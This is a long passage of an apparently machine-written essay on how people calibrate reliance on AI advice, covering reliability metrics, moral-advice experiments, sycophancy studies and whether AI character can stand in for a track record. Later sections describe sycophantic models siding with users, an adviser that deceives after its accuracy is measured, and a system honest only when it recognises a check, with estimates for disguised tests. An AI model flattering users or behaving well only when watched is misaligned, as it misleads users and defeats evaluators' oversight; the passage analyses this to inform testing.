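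Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, gave 1,224 people several indicators of a model's reliability at once. Before people had any feedback, high stated confidence in a prediction made them believe it more but didn't reliably make them more likely to follow it. In the groups whose model performed poorly, raising the stated accuracy from 60 to 90 percent increased switching to the model's prediction by 5.5 percentage points. Once people had learned the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, this observed accuracy affected switching about four times as strongly as the stated accuracy did. They were giving a lot of weight to a small sample, since 11 right answers out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 32 to 77 percent.

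A mid-range reliability score may not change how much people rely on a system. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), 281 people decided on ten loan applications with advice from an AI system. Telling them that the system was 75 percent accurate did not change how often they followed it, and neither did adding a comparison, such as the reliability of a five-day weather forecast. This fits the speed-dating result, in which only figures of 90 percent or more made a difference. People may already expect an AI system to be right roughly 60 to 75 percent of the time. Bhattacharya and colleagues' participants guessed that theirs had been right three times in five.

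Participants in the loan study would have done better by following the system's advice more often. Their final decisions were right 52 percent of the time, while the system was right in seven of the ten cases. The researchers suspect that participants understood the reliability score well enough but overestimated their own ability. If so, a better score would not help them much.

The experiment that comes closest to varying the score itself is by Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*. In it, 272 people judged whether 40 individuals earned more than $80,000, most of them with advice from a system that was right 80 percent of the time:

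| What people saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 78.0% |
| Advice only | 79.0% |
| Advice and its overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Advice and its confidence in each prediction | 82.5% |
| Advice, its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. A score for similar cases therefore seems more useful than an overall one, since it can show people where to be careful. But this score can also mislead them. The researchers made it high on half of the system's errors, and people who saw it were more likely to accept those errors than people who saw only the advice. Participants learned the right answer after every decision, so the results may not carry over to advice that nobody checks.

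No known experiment has shown one group a system's accuracy and another group its F1 or Matthews correlation while keeping the advice the same. Rechkemmer and Yin list precision, recall and F1 as a subject for future work. People might treat an F1 of 0.95 like 95 percent accuracy, or they might ignore a metric they don't recognise.

Yin and colleagues describe a survey by Kay and colleagues in which people judging four imaginary applications generally gave recall more weight than precision, though how much more varied by application. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, several patients found a stated accuracy reassuring enough on its own, but four wanted to know what false positives and false negatives would mean for them. One of those four also said she probably wouldn't trust a system less than 75 percent accurate. The interviews were about imaginary products, so they show what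 some people ask for, not how they would act.

Researchers who study reliance also have to choose a score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised people's overall score by about 3 percentage points. That score gives following right advice three times the weight of overriding wrong advice, because three-quarters of the advice was right. If the two had equal weight, the gain from the same behaviour would be about 1.2 points. If only a quarter of the advice had been right and people had behaved the same way, explanations would have lowered the score slightly.

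### Three partial remedies

Nobody can consider every standard, so some arbitrariness will remain. People can reduce it by stating and examining their standards, involving a wider range of people in the design, and giving buyers and users a real choice.

Scrutiny has the best evidence behind it. The physicists' audits found large faults that anyone quoting the original benchmark scores would have missed. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks, documents many shortcomings and recommends mapping what can and can't be measured before choosing a metric. The loan officer can do some of this scrutiny without expertise by asking for the four counts instead of a score. From the counts, the officer can work out in a minute how many defaulters the system misses, how often its refusals are right and whether it does better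 than approving everyone.

The officer should also ask how many tests the developer ran. If a system that is right 80 percent of the time takes 20 different tests of 100 questions each, its best score will typically be about 87 percent, just by luck. A developer who reports only that score gives a false impression of the system, even though the score is real.

Involving different people helps most when the designers have overlooked something. The designers of the blood-oxygen devices probably tested them mostly on people like themselves, and a more varied team might have caught the problem early. Variety helps less when people's standards conflict. A banker, a refused applicant and a regulator could all study the two lending systems carefully and still prefer different ones. Bringing them together makes the disagreement visible, but somebody still has to choose a system. A more varied panel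 might also agree less often, so a benchmark like TASTE, which keeps only clear preferences, would keep fewer pairs.

Competition is the weakest remedy where ground truth is missing. Shoppers will return a soap dispenser that doesn't detect their hands, so manufacturers have a reason to fix it. Competition works less well when the buyer isn't the user, as with a dispenser in a public toilet that fails to detect darker skin. Loan applicants don't choose the bank's system either, and the bank can't see which refusals were wrong, so neither is in a position to switch to a better one.

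Competition may make matters worse, because it can reward the most flattering figure. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that developers use accuracy as a selling point, although findings differ on whether revealing it improves users' performance. A bank can reduce this problem by choosing the test itself. It could give every vendor the same past applications, including some it would normally have refused but approved anyway, withhold the outcomes, and compare the four counts. Before it sees any results, it should write down how many customers it is willing to refuse wrongly to avoid one default.

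## Moral and personal advice with no agreed right answer

A bank has to decide how many good customers it should be willing to refuse to avoid one default. This is partly a question of fairness, and the bank cannot answer that part from records of past loans. Many personal questions are similar. Suppose someone is burned out and behind on preparing an important presentation for Monday, but their best friend, Maya, has spent months planning her 30th birthday party and is anxious about it. Should they go to the party or stay at home and work?

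People deciding whether to go out late can check the facts in an AI system's advice, such as how much a late night usually harms people's work. But there may be no fact about whether they should go, and then they have to calibrate their reliance to something other than whether the advice is correct.

### What good advice could match

One possible standard for calibrating reliance is moral truth, if some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. This standard explains how whole societies could sincerely accept slavery and still be wrong. But there is no agreed way to find the right answers. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, point out that anyone who builds a moral adviser has to choose an ethical theory to test it against. Utilitarianism judges actions only by their consequences, while deontological theories also count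 duties and rights, and the two can disagree about whether to kill one person to save several. Some philosophers have hoped that AI could act like an "ideal observer", a dispassionate and consistent judge, and people can at least check whether an adviser is consistent.

Advice could instead match the decision-maker's considered values, meaning what they would still care about if they knew the facts and had thought it through. People have a strong claim to run their lives by their own values, and they can write those values down before they ask for advice. But the same values often support more than one option. Someone who puts friendship first might go because Maya needs support, or stay at home because they would be too drained to be good company. Considered values can also be selfish, and acting on them may harm other people.

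A third standard is the quality of the reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish deferring to an adviser from weighing the adviser's reasons. Someone whose only reason for thinking it wrong to eat meat is that a priest said so is deferring. Some philosophers would accept deferring to an adviser with better judgement, but many object that it stunts moral growth and is inauthentic. Weighing reasons avoids these problems, and a good reason is still good even if it comes from an unreliable source. However, hard dilemmas usually have good reasons on both sides, and people who accept them all can still disagree about which matter more.

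Finally, good advice might be advice that the person still endorses months later. This standard allows for second thoughts and for consequences that take time to appear. But the later judgment comes too late to help with the decision, and the person never sees how the other option would have turned out. The advice may also have changed how the person judges it. For example, if an adviser talks someone out of apologising, that person may lose a friend and still become more certain of having been right.

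None of these standards works alone. When a choice mostly affects the person making it, their considered values are the best target, and the reasons given for the advice are the best evidence of whether it serves those values. When the choice would harm other people, the reasons should also make sense from their point of view.

### Advice that moves people in either direction

How much people rely on moral advice doesn't seem to depend on the reasons it gives. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022, in several wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then showed people one of these answers alongside a dilemma. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes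 a stranger off a bridge into its path. They told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

In a follow-up with 1,269 people, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, removed the argument from some of the answers and left only the recommendation. The table gives the share of people who judged it right to push the stranger:

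| Experiment and stated source | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| First, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% |
| First, moral adviser | 72% | 17% |
| Follow-up, ChatGPT with argument | 70% | 27% |
| Follow-up, ChatGPT without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Follow-up, moral adviser with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Follow-up, moral adviser without argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice reversed the majority view in every row, and removing the argument made no significant difference. Among people who followed ChatGPT, those who saw an argument rated the advice as more plausible (4.3 against 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 6), so the argument may have made the advice seem better without making it more influential.

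In the first experiment, 80 percent of people said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Krügel and colleagues had assigned the advice at random, so if people were right, the groups who received opposite advice should have reported similar views when asked what they would have thought without it. Their reported views differed, and in three of four comparisons the gap was no smaller than the gap between their actual judgements.

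These figures probably overstate the influence on a typical reader. The first experiment's analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice, and careless readers may be harder to sway. People may also be easier to sway on whether to push a stranger off a bridge, because few have a settled view on it. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found in two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice worked much like an expert's, but that neither had much influence on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

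Landes and colleagues used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. In their third study, 663 people gave a view, consulted an AI adviser about other matters, saw its recommendation to take the self-interested option, and answered again. A recommendation followed only by a restatement of the dilemma moved people about seven points toward that option on a 100-point scale, and one with good reasons was no more persuasive. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price, moved people about seven points away from it.

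Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice if it seems good enough. The results fit that conclusion, but people may instead have supplied the missing argument themselves, since the reason for selling at the higher price is obvious and the restatement mentioned the $300. The experiment can't distinguish someone who defers from someone who thinks again and finds the same reason.

Distrusting AI moral advice does little to stop people from being influenced by it. In the first study by Landes and colleagues, people rated a human philosopher as more reliable than an AI system but moved no further towards the philosopher's advice than towards the AI's. Across four studies with 2,604 people, Myers and Everett found that people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, and trusted both less when they gave utilitarian advice. Participants also expected AI to be utilitarian. This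 wariness may depend on the situation. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes participants who credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency when the stakes were high, especially if it recommended a utilitarian trade-off.

In the second study, some of the 490 participants first used an AI adviser that had recommended things like interpretive dance and potted plants for a struggling group project. They rated it far below an adviser that had given sensible answers, yet its later advice on a dilemma was about as persuasive. The later advice was sensible, so judging it on its merits would have been reasonable. But if people were only weighing reasons, advice with good reasons should have swayed them more than advice with no reasons, and in the third study it didn't.

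### Right advice, wrong reasons

An adviser can agree with someone's decision and not their reasons, or with their reasons and not their decision. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested which kind of agreement people prefer. Their 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, completed a standard questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, including the one about Maya. Each dilemma set two values against each other. The researchers assumed that a participant's higher-scoring value favoured one of the options, and built three AI advisers around that assumption. For someone who ranks caring for friends above achievement, the advisers answered the question about Maya's party as follows. The last column gives how often participants chose each kind of adviser across all eight dilemmas as the one they would want to ask:

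| Adviser matches | Recommendation | Reason given | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go | Maya needs your support | 31% |
| Decision only | Go | Handling pressure well builds your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | You would be too drained to be a good friend | 40% |

The adviser that matched only the reasons scored 8 points higher than the one that matched both and 10 points higher than the one that matched only the decision. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The other two advisers did about equally well, so among advisers that recommended the expected option, sharing the participant's reasons made no detectable difference.

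Participants then chose whether to use the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would say. For six tasks, such as apologising to a friend or choosing between job candidates, they picked one adviser to consult and one to act on their behalf, or declined. They also decided whether to let an adviser draft replies to five friends. They declined all three advisers in 12 percent of choices about consulting, 27 percent about drafting and 38 percent about acting. Consulting and acting are the fairest to compare because they involved the same six tasks. Participants with the strongest priorities among their values declined drafts most often, 41 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those with the weakest.

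No adviser was a clear favourite for these tasks. The adviser that matched only people's reasons lost its lead over the one that matched both their reasons and their conclusion, a shift of about 13 points. People may welcome a different conclusion when they can still reject it, but want the conclusion they favour when someone else will act on it. The tasks were also new and the replies were hidden, so the loss of control may not explain the change in preferences.

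Park and colleagues suggest that people like to hear an alternative that starts from their own values. But some participants may simply have liked being given an unselfish reason to choose the self-interested option. In the questionnaire, 107 of the 121 participants ranked concern for others above personal success and status. In half of the dilemmas, the adviser that matched only their reasons therefore usually recommended the self-interested option and gave an unselfish reason for it. For example, it told them to charge a friend for playing at her charity event because a clear fee would protect the friendship. The preference for this adviser was stronger in these dilemmas. The study can't settle which explanation is right, because the researchers inferred which option participants favoured from their values instead of asking them what they would do. They also measured which adviser people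 wanted to ask, not whether they would have followed the advice.

### When an adviser agrees for a different reason

Suppose the person in the dilemma tells an AI system that they think they should go to the party because Maya has always been there for them. The system also recommends going, but because keeping a demanding commitment will show discipline and strengthen their reputation. The person must then decide whether this advice supports their view.

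The recommendation alone adds almost nothing, because the person revealed their view before asking and can't rule out an echo.

That leaves the reason, which they should judge as if it had come without a recommendation. Their colleagues will probably never hear about the party, but they will all see the presentation, so reputation is probably a reason to stay at home. The reply is therefore a weak argument for a conclusion they already held, and they should be no surer of it than before. They would have had reason to be surer if the reply had included new information relevant to what they care about, for instance that anxious hosts tend to remember which close friends came.

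They can also change the facts and see whether the two reasons still support the same choice. If Maya said she would rather have a quiet dinner next week, their own reason for going would mostly disappear, but the point about discipline would remain. An adviser that really reasoned from reputation would then give them poor advice. Myers and Everett's participants seem to have expected something like this, because even when they agreed with an AI adviser's decision, they expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser.

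The reply that recommends staying at home may be more useful, although it contradicts them. If they really would be too exhausted to be good company, that is a reason not to go by their own standard, and they need an answer to it. They might decide to go for an hour.

Readers can easily miss differences in the reasons behind advice. In a study by Park and colleagues, people identified the intended value 94 percent of the time when they read a single reply. But when they compared two replies that recommended the same option for different reasons, they rated how much the reasons differed at only 3 out of 5 on average.

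A persuasive reply is also weak evidence that its conclusion follows from its reasons. The language model GPT-5.5 wrote replies for every combination of option and value. Another model rated the final replies almost equally persuasive, averaging 4.06 out of 5 when the value naturally supported the option and 4.00 when it naturally supported the opposite option.

### Why people's ratings cannot settle it

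Companies often judge advice by asking users how good it was. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that this favours advisers that take the user's side. They gave 11 language models stories from a web forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. When readers had blamed the writer, the models judged the writer not to be in the wrong 51 percent of the time on average.

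The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person whom the forum had blamed, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other:

| Difference made by a supportive adviser | Imagined quarrels | Real quarrels |
|---|---|---|
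| Belief that they were in the right (seven-point scale) | +1.5 to +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (seven-point scale) | −1.0 to −1.5 | −0.5 |

Participants nevertheless rated the supportive replies as 9 to 15 percent better. They also trusted the supportive chatbot more, including its moral integrity, and were more willing to use it again. Many described it as objective or honest, at about the same rate as people whom the chatbot had criticised.

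The evidence that supportive advice misled people is stronger for the imagined quarrels than for the real ones. Nobody knows who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated, and others may have apologised when they had done nothing wrong. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the critical chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. There was also no neutral chatbot, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference came from support and how much from criticism. The imagined quarrels at least had an outside verdict, although it came from forum readers who had heard only one side and may share the norms of their community.

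Even so, the results show why a rating can't measure the quality of such advice. Only one party to the quarrel gives the rating, and the supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. People also rate the advice just after it has made them surer that they were right, so it has already influenced their judgment. Asking for the rating a few months later might not help if that confidence lasts, and Cheng and colleagues did not test whether it does.

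Advice can also have more influence when people think less of the adviser. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, participants thought better of the adviser when it recommended the generous option, but its self-interested advice moved them further (22 points against 15), possibly because people who already lean towards generosity have more room to move the other way.

Training models on people's preferences makes the problem worse. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced a test for this kind of sycophancy, found that the preference datasets used in training implicitly reward it. A high rating may then mean only that the model has learned to get high ratings.

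### Checks that do not need a right answer

Retelling a dispute from the other person's side is the most informative check, because an adviser that sides with whoever is speaking will contradict itself. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four chatbots 1,000 quarrels, each told once from each side. In one version of one quarrel, a 15-year-old was angry with a parent who went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the parent asked whether it was wrong to take a much-needed night out with colleagues. Both were told they had done nothing wrong.

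DeepSeek's model cleared both sides in 43 percent of the quarrels when the researchers used its ordinary chat website, and in 82 percent when they used its API. If exactly one person was at fault in each quarrel, one of the two verdicts was wrong whenever the model cleared both sides. At most 78.5 percent of the website's verdicts (100 − 43/2) and 59 percent of the API's could then have been right. But both people may have been blameless in some quarrels, and the models couldn't indicate this because they had to answer with only a verdict.

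The other three forms of sycophancy that Klem and Peters measured, such as softening criticism, were generally more common on the chat websites, so people should test the version they use. In a new conversation, the person could write as Maya, whose best friend may miss her birthday to prepare for work, and ask whether she is right to feel let down. They have to tell her side as fairly as their own, or the test will only show that the system responds to slanted stories. Passing doesn't show that the advice is good, since the system can blame the same person both times and be wrong.

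Rewording the question is a quicker check. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that language models tend to favour inaction and to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when two wordings are logically equivalent. If a system says no to both "Should I go to the party?" and "Should I stay at home instead?", the answers show its tendency to say no and don't help the person decide whether to go.

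Krügel and colleagues recommend asking a chatbot for alternative arguments, though they did not test whether this helps. The person could ask for the strongest case on each side without revealing which side they prefer. They could also avoid asking for a recommendation, since one given without reasons influenced people as much as one with reasons. A strong opposing case doesn't show that they are wrong, because a language model can write one against almost any position. It is useful if it contains a fact they can check or a consideration they had missed. They can compare it with the reasons they wrote down before asking.

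Some of the facts they need aren't in any of the replies. One is how much Maya would mind, and she can tell them that better than the AI system can.

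## Whether moral character can stand in for a track record

People sometimes let someone they trust do a job that person has never done. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, give the example of asking your partner, who has never cut hair, for a haircut. Your partner knows how you would feel about a careless cut, so you can expect them to do their best. The AI system likewise has no track record of advice on the new plastic, but if the museum conservators had good reason to think it cared about getting the advice right, perhaps they could rely on it anyway.

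Many policies and guidelines, including the European Union's, call for "trustworthy AI". The philosophers Dorsch and Deroy think this goal is a mistake. They argue that AI cannot be morally trustworthy, and that people don't need it to be if they have good scores for its reliability.

### Why reliability might be enough

Their argument has six steps:

1. Moral trust is more than reliance, because it includes a moral judgement that the adviser will do the right thing for the right reasons.
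2. AI systems cannot act for moral reasons, so moral trust in them is always a mistake.
3. People are vulnerable to an AI system's advice because it may be wrong and they may not notice. Calibrated reliance would remove this vulnerability.
4. Moral trust helps when nobody knows how well the adviser does the task, as with the haircut.
5. If developers trained a system on data with ground truth, its reliability scores show how well it does the task.
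6. For such systems, therefore, people need reliability scores and not moral trust.

Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Some say it adds goodwill, while others say it adds sensitivity to moral values or a stake in the other person's interests. Dorsch and Deroy think all these accounts involve a moral judgement. If your cousin is reliable, you have a reason to count on them for a lift from the airport. But if you also know they are dishonest, their reliability becomes a reason for caution, because you can rely on them to behave badly.

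Dorsch and Deroy draw on the philosopher Allan Gibbard to argue that AI cannot act for moral reasons. Gibbard holds that a norm guides someone only if they understand it as a norm or feel its pull. A child who decides not to steal because stealing is wrong is following a norm, while Jupiter moves according to the laws of physics without understanding them or feeling their pull. Dorsch and Deroy place AI systems nearer to Jupiter. They argue that these systems cannot represent a norm as something that might be mistaken, and that they cannot feel its pull because emotion requires a body that must regulate itself to survive.

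This step is open to dispute because language models can discuss at length whether a norm is good, and philosophers disagree about whether that could ever amount to understanding the norm. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this step, because Dorsch and Deroy also argue that a system with perfect morals would be no easier to rely on correctly.

### The child-welfare screener

The main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child-welfare staff decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. When someone phones in a report, the tool combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score that predicts how likely child-welfare services are to be involved with the family in the long term. If the score is above a certain threshold, staff must investigate. Otherwise, a staff member called a screener decides, using the score as one piece of information. Screeners often have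 information that the tool lacks. For example, they may know that parents in a custody dispute are reporting each other repeatedly out of spite, while the score tends to rise with every report.

Dorsch and Deroy imagine replacing the tool with a morally perfect person. The screener would still have to work out whether that person's score was accurate. Accuracy depends on knowing what predicts mistreatment, and someone with no morals could know that. An emotional system would be no more useful. If it reported that fear had led it to give a family 15 out of 20, the screener would have to find out what it was afraid of. An explanation, such as a parent's recent drug charges, would help more, but a system can supply one without understanding right and wrong.

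This shows that good morals do not make an adviser accurate. They could still help with calibration, because a morally perfect person would also warn the screener when a score was doubtful. They might say, for example, that a score was probably too high because five reports had come from the same former spouse. Dorsch and Deroy could answer that engineers can build in such a warning. They say much the same about a tool that learned to discount spiteful reports, which they would call more reliable but not more moral.

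The example also has less ground truth than the argument requires. The tool predicts whether child-welfare services will be involved, not whether anyone is harming the child. Services can be involved with a family that has done nothing wrong, and they can also miss a family where a child is being harmed. Like the hospital system that predicted cost instead of need, the tool could predict involvement accurately and still mislead a screener who wants to know whether a child is in danger.

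### A score for the whole system

Dorsch and Deroy propose giving the screener a second number to show how far to trust the first. They suggest F1, which they write is also known as model confidence. But F1 measures reliability over a set of cases, which differs from the confidence a model states in a single case.

Suppose the tool has an F1 of 0.80 and gives two families each a score of 18 out of 20. One family's file is complete and resembles thousands of earlier ones, but half of the other's records are missing. The F1 is the same for both, so the screener can't use it to decide which score to doubt.

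Dorsch and Deroy also point out that the tool uses logistic regression, a statistical method that calculates a probability for each case. That probability is specific to the family, but it estimates the same risk as the screening score. To show how far to trust the estimate, the tool would need to report something else, such as a range. An estimate of 80 percent deserves more weight if the risk could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to 85 percent than if it could be anywhere from 40 to 95.

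The distinction matters to the argument because people respond differently to the two kinds of number. Rechkemmer and Yin found this in the experiment that Dorsch and Deroy cite to support reliability scores. A screener could use both numbers, as long as someone had checked the stated confidence against known outcomes.

### What the scores leave out

Dorsch and Deroy limit their claim to systems trained on data with ground truth. In a footnote, they consider whether moral trust could justify using AI on novel tasks, as it justifies the haircut. They answer that using a system without the required training would, as far as they know, violate ethical codes and be bad engineering, so the question matters little in practice.

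Critics accept that people should use reliability scores as far as possible, but argue that trust still has a minimal role where the scores fall short. Every task is partly new, they point out, because the cases a system handles in use never exactly match its training data. That data may be old, leave out some groups or contain no examples of deliberate attempts to fool the system. Someone also has to choose which scores to report, and that choice can be biased even if every score is correct. People could trust engineers or regulators to choose well, or judge how well the law and the market usually correct bad choices. If it were possible to build an AI system that was sensitive to moral norms, its good character could be a further reason for confidence.

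The larger role for moral character is in general-purpose systems such as chatbots. Developers publish many scores for these systems, but not for most of the things people ask about. The conservators can learn little from a high score on general knowledge about whether to rely on advice about an unfamiliar plastic. Telling people not to use AI for novel tasks won't solve this, since many will do so anyway and may not know beforehand how much is at stake. The critics claim only that morally trustworthy AI would have a role, not that it is possible or would be the best solution.

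The minimal role is hard to defend for the choice of scores. The bank's lending system has an F1 of 0.95 but misses 90 of every 100 defaulters. A well-meaning system might volunteer this, but the loan officer could learn it from a table of the four counts. Good character also would not settle how many good customers the bank should refuse to avoid one default, because decent people disagree about that. The role is easier to defend for novel cases, where a well-meaning adviser could tell people that its scores no longer apply.

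Dorsch and Deroy do not appear to have published a reply to these objections.

### What it is worth to decline

To see how much such a warning could help, suppose an adviser faces a new task made up of two-option questions and has a 50 percent chance of being competent at it. If it is competent, it answers 95 percent of questions correctly, and if not, it guesses and gets 50 percent right. An adviser that always answers will be right 72.5 percent of the time on average (0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 50).

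Now suppose that the adviser declines to answer 80 percent of the time when it isn't competent, and always answers when it is. It then answers 60 percent of the time, and 87.5 percent of those answers are right (0.525/0.6). In general, if c is the chance that it is competent and d is how often it declines when it is not:

accuracy of the answers given = [0.95c + 0.5(1 − c)(1 − d)] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − d)]

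The same formula can compare the two residual roles. A system working on a familiar task may be competent in 95 percent of cases and out of its depth in the rest:

| | Chance of competence | Accuracy if it always answers | Accuracy if it declines 80% of the time when not competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a few novel cases | 95% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| New task | 50% | 72.5% | 87.5% |

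Declining adds less than two percentage points on the familiar task but 15 on the new one. Dorsch and Deroy are therefore nearly right about the systems they discuss, since anything else adds little when those systems have good scores. Their argument is much weaker when a chatbot is asked a question that nobody has tested it on.

The formula also helps to explain why trusting your partner to cut your hair can be reasonable. A considerate person who doubted their ability would probably refuse, so their willingness is evidence that they can do it, even though good character doesn't teach the skill. With the numbers above, an adviser's decision to answer raises the chance that it is competent from 50 to 83 percent. Greater care would add much less. If the adviser never declined but got 99 percent right when competent instead of 95, its overall accuracy would rise by only two points, to 74.5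 percent.

These gains depend on the adviser declining more often when it is not competent. If it declined 80 percent of the time whether or not it was competent, it would still be right only 72.5 percent of the time when it answered. The decision-maker also needs a better option than guessing on the questions the adviser declines. If they guess, their accuracy over all the questions is 72.5 percent, the same as if the adviser had always answered. If they take those questions to a colleague who gets 80 percent right, it rises to 84.5 percent.

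### Honesty and self-monitoring

An adviser that declines at the right moments has to do two things: notice that it isn't competent, and admit it. Noticing is self-monitoring, and admitting is honesty. The rate of declining is the product of the two, so an adviser that notices 80 percent of the time and then admits it a quarter of the time declines in only 20 percent of the cases where it should:

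| Notices that it is not competent | Admits what it notices | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 80% | 100% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 25% | 75% |
| 20% | 100% | 75% |
| 100% | 0% | 72.5% |
| 0% | 100% | 72.5% |

An honest adviser that doesn't know its own limits is no more useful than a dishonest one that does. People with good intentions can still misjudge their abilities, as when someone gives a partner they love a terrible haircut because they sincerely thought it would be easy.

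This kind of honesty does not require morals. Engineers could program a system to decline whenever its internal confidence falls below a threshold, and if this caught 80 percent of its failures, the system would reach the same 87.5 percent. This supports Dorsch and Deroy, who say that AI needs an analogue of metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. In their design, a system evaluates its decisions, compares them with an internal model of its performance and uses the result to correct itself.

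On a new task without ground truth, however, the system receives no corrections. It has to judge its competence from what it learned on other tasks, and it may fail to detect its errors on the very questions it gets wrong. The conservators would need to know how reliably the system detects when it lacks knowledge about unfamiliar plastics, and they have no record of that either. If they consider two possibilities equally likely, that the system declines 80 percent of the time when it isn't competent and that it never declines, they should expect 78 percent of its answers to be right.

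Current models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis measured guessing rates of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If the models guessed at those rates whenever they were not competent in the example above, about 78 percent of GPT's answers and 93 percent of Gemini's would be right. Few people would conclude that Gemini has the better moral character. Its developers may have trained it to be more cautious, and the measured rate does not show how many questions it declined but could have answered. The difference is still useful to someone choosing an adviser, whatever its cause.

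### When motives would matter

The best argument for relying on moral character is that it should hold when nobody is checking. An adviser who tells the truth only for fear of exposure has no reason to do so when the advice can't be checked against ground truth. Such an adviser could be honest on every question with a known answer and careless or self-serving on the rest. An adviser who cared about the truth for its own sake would behave the same in both cases, so knowing why an adviser is honest helps predict what they will do.

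A programmed rule for when a chatbot declines to answer gives less assurance of this kind. The company that runs the chatbot may find that people prefer confident answers and change the rule so that it declines less often. Users who cannot check the answers would probably not notice. A system that declined because it cared about the people asking might resist such pressure, although the company could perhaps retrain the system's motives too.

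Character also protects people from deliberate deception, which does more damage when the adviser is competent. Suppose an adviser always answers, but in one case in ten chooses the option it believes is wrong. Its accuracy falls from 72.5 to 68 percent on the new task, and from 92.8 to 84.2 percent on the familiar task, where it usually knows the right answer. If the deception began only after the developers had measured the system's accuracy, the published score would not reflect it.

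Good motives would therefore be valuable if people could establish that an AI system had them, but the comparison with the haircut is weak on this point.

### Character needs its own record

You know your partner's character from living with them and seeing how they treat you when they are tired and whether they own up to mistakes. Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge in a footnote that the example involves two kinds of reliability. Your partner has no record at cutting hair but has a long one of keeping moral norms. Your trust therefore still rests on a track record, but one of conduct rather than of cutting hair.

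The haircut is also unusually low-risk, because you will see the result within the hour, your partner knows that you will, and hair grows back. Few people would let the same partner take out their appendix. The conservators, unlike the person getting the haircut, will have to wait twenty years to see how the plastic has aged.

A record of an AI system's honesty is harder to compile. A false statement is a lie only if the system had the correct information, so testers have to establish what information it had as well as what was true. A system that is honest only when someone can check will also pass every test it recognises. Suppose the conservators think their system is equally likely to be always honest or honest only when someone can check. If it can recognise every question with a known answer, a thousand honest replies to such questions give them no reason to change that estimate.

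Testers can do better by disguising the test, for example by asking about an unpublished result that only they know, so that the question looks uncheckable. Suppose the disguise fools the less honest kind of system in one test out of ten, and the system then lies half the time. Each test has a 5 percent chance of exposing it. It would pass 60 tests only 4.6 percent of the time, so 60 honest replies would raise the odds that a system is always honest from even to about 22 to 1. This holds only if lies are as common on the testers' questions as on the ones people will ask in practice.

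*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes a broader way to measure AI character, adapting methods psychologists use on people. It would give each system a profile of its dispositions, including whether its confidence matches its accuracy, whether it distinguishes sources from its own inventions, and whether its answers stay the same when a user applies pressure. Testers would question the system in many ways, vary the wording and repeat the tests over time. They could do some of this without an answer key, such as checking whether a system changes its answer when a user disapproves, but they would need one to measure whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

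The profile covers only the domain and version the testers examined, and the proposal describes it as "a snapshot, not a permanent identity." That limit is sensible, but it removes most of the appeal of using character as a substitute for a track record. A partner's honesty about money is some evidence of their honesty about haircuts. If a system's honesty about medicine is little evidence of its honesty about plastics, the conservators need a record of its character in their own field, which is about as hard to get as a record of its accuracy.

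Evidence from 2026 suggests that the limit is realistic. The DeepSeek model that Klem and Peters tested judged quarrels differently through its API than on its chat website, and the AI advisers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues argued for or against the truth as instructed. People also behave differently in different company, but a few lines of hidden text do not usually make an honest friend lie. Any judgement of an AI system's character therefore has to take into account its instructions and whoever writes them.

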